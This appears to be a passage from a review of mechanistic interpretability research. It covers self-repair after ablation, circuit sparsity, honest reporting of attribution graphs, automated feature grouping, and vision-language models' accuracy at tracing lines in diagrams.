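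*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes two simple mechanisms by which removing a component could leave the output unchanged. In erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, so the first never affects the output. In self-repair, the later component does nothing until the first is removed, then supplies the missing signal. Removing only the first component can't show whether it never mattered or has a perfect backup.

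Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as specially written prompts. It varied greatly between prompts and was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to a step that rescales the model's internal numbers and part to small sets of neurons.

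Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that any score that measures components one at a time in the intact model can be the same for a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component. Their method measures the effect of removing each component once with the main components working and once with them removed, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. On the circuit from 2022, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken on the intact model and 50% for chance.

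Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were responding to the main signal all along. Instead of simply deleting the signal, they varied its strength while four models judged statements true or false. Over the normal range of the signal, the contribution of most components they tested followed a straight line:

contribution = fixed part + slope × strength of the signal

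The signal has a strength of 1 in the intact model and 0 when removed. A component with a negative slope counteracts changes in the signal. If its fixed part is +0.3 and its slope is −0.3, it contributes nothing in the intact model and +0.3 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to become active only when the main component fails.

Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at strengths Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. This is strong evidence that much of what looks like an emergency response is not one. But the proportion of counterweights probably doesn't apply to other tasks, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

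The two accounts are compatible, since a counterweight whose fixed part and slope cancel would look dormant in the intact model. Backups and released opposition can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from a 410-million-parameter model, one at a time. The response from backup heads grew, while the heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

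An attribution graph describes the intact model and normally leaves out inactive features, so it can omit a backup. If switching off a node on the main path barely changes the answer, the model may still normally reach the answer through that path.

Using two kinds of test helps. One removes a signal from a working run of the model, and the other restores a signal to a run in which the researcher has disrupted the inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines them to distinguish three ways in which inputs can work together:

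| How two inputs combine | Remove one from a working run | Restore one to a disrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both are necessary | Output lost | No change |
| OR: either is enough | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER: each adds a part | Output partly lost | Output partly restored |

A researcher who only removes signals will miss both inputs to an OR, and one who only restores them will miss both inputs to an AND.

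### How concentrated circuits are

A short explanation may still be good if a few components account for most of the effect. Some strong evidence that this happens comes from the true-or-false task, where one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of each model's preference for the right answer.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly when the researchers held all other neurons at their average activity. The preference almost disappeared when they instead held those 200 at their average.

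The connections were much less concentrated. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80% of the preference, an average of 100 edges leaving each neuron. Even a circuit with few nodes can therefore contain a very large number of paths, and a list of its important neurons may summarize it fairly even when a single path through them doesn't.

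On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' software kept 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So some steps are concentrated in few enough neurons to be named. But the researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

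In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the computation was in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using ordinary sentences. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next word, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability the model spread over possible next words. Beyond that, each additional edge made little difference. One of their example graphs, for a 100-token text, has about five million edges, so 0.1% is 5,000 edges and 1% is 50,000. Recovering the prediction also took more edges when the model was less certain of the next word, so short explanations probably work best for confident answers.

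Yu and colleagues showed that one or two features can control an answer when pushed far beyond their usual range. On a task about whether a sentence is positive or negative, the sets of features that preserved an answer had an average of only 1.5 features, with each feature set to 6.5 times the highest activity recorded for it. These small sets seem to show even more concentration, but the experiment doesn't show that those features normally produce the answer.

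Researchers can also train models to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the strengths of the connections inside the model) to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

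One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end. For circuits like this, Gao and colleagues checked that the circuit was enough to do the task and that the model did badly without it. A person can follow every path in a circuit of this size, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

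Individual connections may also be easier to understand in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have a recognisable role on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

These results don't show that the models people use have circuits this simple. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their models are also very inefficient to train and run, and were still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

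But their work shows that a simple explanation can be useful even if it omits many smaller effects, because it can predict new mistakes. One model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did, even when nothing was removed from the model. Long lists also caused this mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

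Interventions can also show that a plausible path is wrong or insufficient. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removing the retrieval heads made the backup heads contribute more. Losing direct input from the retrieval heads can't explain this increase by itself, because blocking only that input did not reproduce it.

### What an honest account would state

A short explanation can be useful but incomplete, so it is best to state what it leaves out. Readers could judge the explanation if they knew how much of the influence it covers, which other paths matter most, and what interventions support it.

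The share of influence should be for the nodes in the explanation, not the whole graph. It should appear alongside the net effect and the totals of the positive and negative effects, because a share based on absolute values hides cancellation. In the example with three paths, the net effect is +0.45, the positive total is +0.75 and the negative total is −0.30. The software should also record the remainder. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing features in models that generate images, collects the influence of unexpanded features in separate error nodes so that the total still adds up.

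**Rival paths.** An account of one path should also name the strongest other paths, including those that work against the answer. For the same example, a fair summary would be "The first path adds 0.40, a second adds 0.35, and a third takes away 0.30." This is hardly longer than describing the first path alone, and from it the reader can tell that removing the third node should increase the effect. When there are thousands of paths, listing the two or three strongest of each sign would show whether the chosen path is exceptional or one of many.

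Researchers should report which nodes or paths they changed, by how much, and what happened, including whether they had to push a feature far outside its normal range. They should also report what happens when they remove the main path and its likely backups together, because removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant.

All three should come from the same model and prompt. In the Dallas example, the 30% share comes from Gemma-2-2B, while the best-known intervention, which changed the answer to "Sacramento", comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. We therefore can't use the intervention to show that the 21 features in Gemma-2-2B work as their labels suggest, or the 30% to estimate how much of Claude's answer depends on Texas.

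## Giving part of the tracing to software

Much of what slows people down in a node-link diagram is easy for a computer. A program can find every node within two hops of a starting point, or the shortest path between two nodes, in a fraction of a second. Crossings and sharp turns don't affect it, because it works from the list of edges. People still have to see the answer, so the program can find the relevant part of the graph and highlight it for them.

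### Highlighting

In *Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams*, Ware and Bobrow (2004) highlighted part of a graph by making it move. In three evaluations, people answered questions about the graph faster and made fewer errors with motion than with static highlighting.

In *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams* (2005), Ware and Bobrow had people select a node with the mouse. The software then highlighted the part of the network around that node, either by making it sway back and forth or with static highlighting. The networks had between 32 and 3,200 nodes, and a typical question was whether there was a red node within two links of the target. People answered quickly with highlighting even on the largest network, but made many errors without it even on the smallest. Motion and static highlighting worked equally well this time, so there is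 much stronger evidence for using highlighting than for using motion to do it.

Motion may be most useful as a second cue. In another experiment, people judged whether two highlighted parts of a network had any nodes in common. They were quick and made few errors when one part moved and a static cue marked the other. A circuit reader has a similar problem when looking for where two chains meet. Software could animate every node that "Dallas" influences and colour every node that "capital" influences. The nodes that were both moving and coloured would be the candidates for the meeting point. Nobody seems to have tried this on an attribution graph.

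Dawson, McGrenere and colleagues tested a different cue in *Ephemeral Paths* (2011), four years before the search-set study. The relevant part of the graph appeared first, and the rest faded in over ten seconds. Because sudden appearances draw attention and gradual ones don't, people should start looking in the right place. The 32 participants saw graphs of 300 nodes and 600 edges and counted the hops from a black node to the nearest blue one. They did this with the fade-in, with static highlighting (circled nodes and thicker, darker edges), with both, and with neither.

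When the highlighted part contained the answer, every kind of highlighting made people faster and more accurate. The combination was never worse than static highlighting and was sometimes faster. The fade-in alone was sometimes the fastest, but there were signs that it led to more errors. Twenty people preferred the combination, nine static highlighting, and three the fade-in.

Dawson and colleagues also made the highlighting unhelpful on half of the trials. For one group of 16 people, it covered everything within three hops of the black node, but the blue node was four or five hops away. People were still faster than with no highlighting, presumably because it had done part of the search for them. For the other 16, the software highlighted the paths to green nodes instead of blue ones. This was meant to mislead people, but they did no worse than with no highlighting.

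That result is encouraging, but it may not apply to circuit reading. The experimenters had told people that the highlighted paths might lead to green nodes, and people could check by looking at the colour of the last node. A misleading path in an attribution graph has no such visible mark. The highlighting was also wrong so often that people had good reason to check it, and they might check less if it were nearly always right.

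Attribution graphs pose another problem because their nodes have so many edges. In the 2011 graphs, the average node had four edges, so roughly 50 nodes at most lay within three hops of it. With 20 inputs per node, highlighting every three-hop path to a node could cover most of the graph. The software would have to select the strongest routes, which again risks leaving out competing ones.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

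Highlighting a path doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know what its nodes mean. The software that Patel and colleagues presented in August 2026 replaces an hour or two of a researcher's time. It costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and about 61 cents for one of about 585.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads five passages that activate a feature, along with the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description of the feature. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. It receives the prompt and the likely answers, but not the edges between features or the features' positions in the graph. Researchers who trace circuits by hand often rely on both.

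The software found the intermediate place in 97 of the 100 two-hop questions about capitals. One of the three failures is reassuring, because the pruned graph had no features for the intermediate place and the software didn't invent a group for it, even though the place was easy to guess from the question. A tool that filled in the expected step would be worse than no tool, but a single case is only weak evidence that this one doesn't do so.

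The software's groups scored better than human ones, 83% to 67%, but the test may have favored the software. The judge worked from descriptions of features, and the software had formed its groups from similar descriptions, while people had also used other information. The wrong options came from features that nobody had put in a group, so a person who left out some relevant features would have made the test harder for their own groups. In a second test, the judge had to pick out passages that activated the group, and both sets of groups scored 82%. It is safer to conclude that the software's groups are about as coherent as human ones.

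Coherent groups can still explain very little. Patel and colleagues ran the software on about 200 addition problems, where earlier research had found one route for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes it produced had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most were named after something visible in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and others had vague names like "year digits". Yet the judge matched features to groups 87% of the time on the 20 arithmetic graphs they scored, so someone who saw only that score would think the software had explained addition well.

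The software's instructions also affect what it finds. They tell the model to discard most groups based on grammar, because words like "of" and "is" rarely explain a factual answer. Prompts about grammar, such as one that tests whether a verb should be singular, are an exception, but the model has to recognise these prompts.

How many nodes the software can group also depends on the kind of node. On the same 100 questions, Patel and colleagues found that it put 60% of transcoder features into groups but only 22% of neurons. On a question about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. Many neurons may represent no clear concept, as Patel and colleagues suggest, or short descriptions may not capture what neurons do.

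### Grouping features by what they do

Two other methods measure how a feature behaves in the model. In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora and colleagues record how much of each neuron's activity comes from each token in the prompt, and how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. Looking only at the text just before a neuron is active would miss much of this, since they found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

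Two neurons belong together if both records are similar. Let *a* be the similarity of their inputs and *c* the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. For each prompt, the combined similarity is

2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens but affect the output differently, so that *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. A plain average would be 0.5, but the formula gives 0.18. If the neurons have opposite effects on the output, the formula gives zero. The software averages these values over all the prompts in which both neurons appear and then forms the groups. A researcher chooses the number of groups.

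A language model then describes each group, and a second one tries to predict the group's measurements from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. On eight groups researchers had chosen by hand, the software's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For effects on the output, the software scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. But the software made 20 attempts at each description and kept the highest-scoring one, so the comparison is not quite fair.

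Arora and colleagues also tested the groups by switching them off. When they switched off the one labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%. These changes fit the labels. Switching off most groups individually had little effect, though other parts of the model may have partly compensated. The same method identified groups that affected how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

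Birardi and Paulo had introduced the other method, probe prompting, in November 2025. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, and the software records how each feature responds to them. For example, one feature was most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the related prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital", so the software labelled it "say capital". The software assigns each feature's role and name using fixed rules, so a person can check which rule led to a label and change it.

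To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another, for example by suppressing the features for Indiana and boosting those for Minnesota. They compared this with changing the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

| Questions | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
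| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The comparison with random features is needed because Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if it worked with any of seven combinations of groups, at any of the strengths they tried. With so many attempts, some swaps might have worked by luck. Random features almost never worked under the same kind of search, so the labels clearly carry information. The low success rate for painters is harder to explain, because the grouping, the attribution graph or the features could be at fault.

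However, a successful swap doesn't show that the model followed the path in the diagram. Some swaps boosted features labelled with the new answer itself. If boosting "say Sacramento" makes the model say "Sacramento", the label is right, but the model may or may not normally reach that answer through California.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human-made ones only on the Dallas graph. They tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin. This worked for 40 states with their own groups for Texas and for 38 with the human-made groups. The results are nearly equal, and the human-made groups contain only 21 features. The software's clearest advantage is that it can make groups for the other 49 graphs, which nobody had annotated.

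### The graph as data and the graph as a picture

All this software works from descriptions, measurements or lists of edges, not from the drawing. A language model that accepts images might instead read a screenshot of a graph, but it would have to recover from the picture information that the data file already contains. It would also have some of the same difficulties as a person.

Hong and colleagues tested such vision-language models on wires that never cross. Each wire had coloured dots along it, and the model had to list them in order. Gemini 3 Flash did this correctly 76.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Depending on the model, in 40% to 54% of the errors the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one.

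They then used a single spiral and varied how tightly it was wound:

| | Loosest spiral | Tightest spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

People rarely lost their place, but these models often did. When Hong and colleagues examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they could always read off the colour of the current dot, but the colour of the next dot along the line became harder to read as they added other lines nearby. The model had apparently registered the dots but kept only a weak record of what connected them.

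Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spiral by 55.5 percentage points, but most other models gained little. GPT-5.4 also wrote nearly seven times as much reasoning text for the tightest spiral as for the loosest. It tried to work out the spiral's geometry, for example by dividing it into rings, instead of following the line. That is a sensible way to solve a spiral, but the edges of a graph don't have such a regular shape.

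*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) added crossings by asking models to list the markers along a line that could cross itself up to 12 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole sequence right 82.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 78.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 12.8%. The models usually did well until the first crossing, where accuracy dropped sharply. Other lines nearby reduced accuracy less at any one point, but their effect built up along the path. More reasoning had mixed effects here too. On a set of hard examples, GPT-5.4 Pro was right 95% of the time when it answered, but it gave no answer in about 40% of cases.

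A more recent test comes closer to reading a whole graph. In *Knossos and Ariadne* (October 2026), Guo, Zhao and colleagues asked models to list every node and edge in pictures of diagrams, such as food webs and circuits. The diagrams averaged about 13 nodes and 23 edges. The score combines the share of real edges that a model finds with the share of its reported edges that are real.

| Model | Score for nodes | Score for edges |
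|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4% | 70.4% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task | 97.8% | 91.6% |

The older GPT-4o scored only 41.2% on edges, so general-purpose models have improved quickly and will probably continue to. But they still find the boxes much more easily than they work out what the lines connect, and errors add up along a path. If a model recovered each edge 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three edges of a three-hop path right only about half the time. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on the simplest diagrams but 76.8% on the hardest, which tend to have more edges and more crossings. Even the hardest diagrams are far smaller than a typical attribution graph.

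For circuit reading, it makes sense to give the software the edges and their weights, and to keep the picture for people. Having software read pictures matters mainly when the data are missing, such as when someone wants to check a diagram in an old paper.

### What remains for people

A person still has to choose the question, because whether an output is worth explaining depends on what the researcher wants to know. Software can suggest candidates, as it did in Patel and colleagues' search through Wikipedia snippets. But people wrote that search's five criteria, which included hidden intermediate steps and competing answers, and made the final choice.

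Labels also need checking, because automation can hide errors. A person who groups features by hand has to read the passages that activate them and will notice some that don't fit, while someone who uses the software sees a few labelled boxes. If the first description of a feature is wrong, the grouping step still uses it, and a judge that reads the same description may approve the result. The automatic scores for the arithmetic groups, for example, did not reveal that the important structure was missing.

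Defenders of automation can reply that interventions test the result directly. It doesn't matter who wrote the label "Texas" if changing those features to California makes the model answer "Sacramento". This reply is strong where a label is wrong, because predictions based on it will fail. But the test has to be demanding, because in three of Birardi and Paulo's four sets of questions, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, and changing it to a particular different answer is much stronger evidence.

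The reply is weaker against vague labels and missing nodes. If switching off a group labeled "digits" ruins the sum, the intervention has confirmed something true but uninformative. Intervening on the groups in a diagram also doesn't test the features that the software left out, which were about 18 of the 45 in an average graph for the questions about capitals. Many of these may be irrelevant, but a person would have to read some of them to find out.

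Manual annotation has hidden errors too. Researchers rarely record why they put one feature in a group and left out another, and Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled an addition feature after reading its example passages. Software at least lets researchers repeat the grouping with different instructions and see what changes. They can be more confident in a group that appears every time than in one that depends on the wording, although every run could contain the same mistake.

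Judging the story as a whole is the hardest part to automate. A chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin is convincing partly because a person would answer the same way, and a language model that groups features has learned the same geography. The researcher and the model may therefore both accept a familiar story too easily. To guard against this, the researcher can write down what each intervention should do before running it, including an outcome that would count against the story. The researcher can also read the raw passages for a random sample of features, both inside and outside the groups. Reading a sample would take minutes instead of hours and restore some of the contact with the evidence that automation removes.
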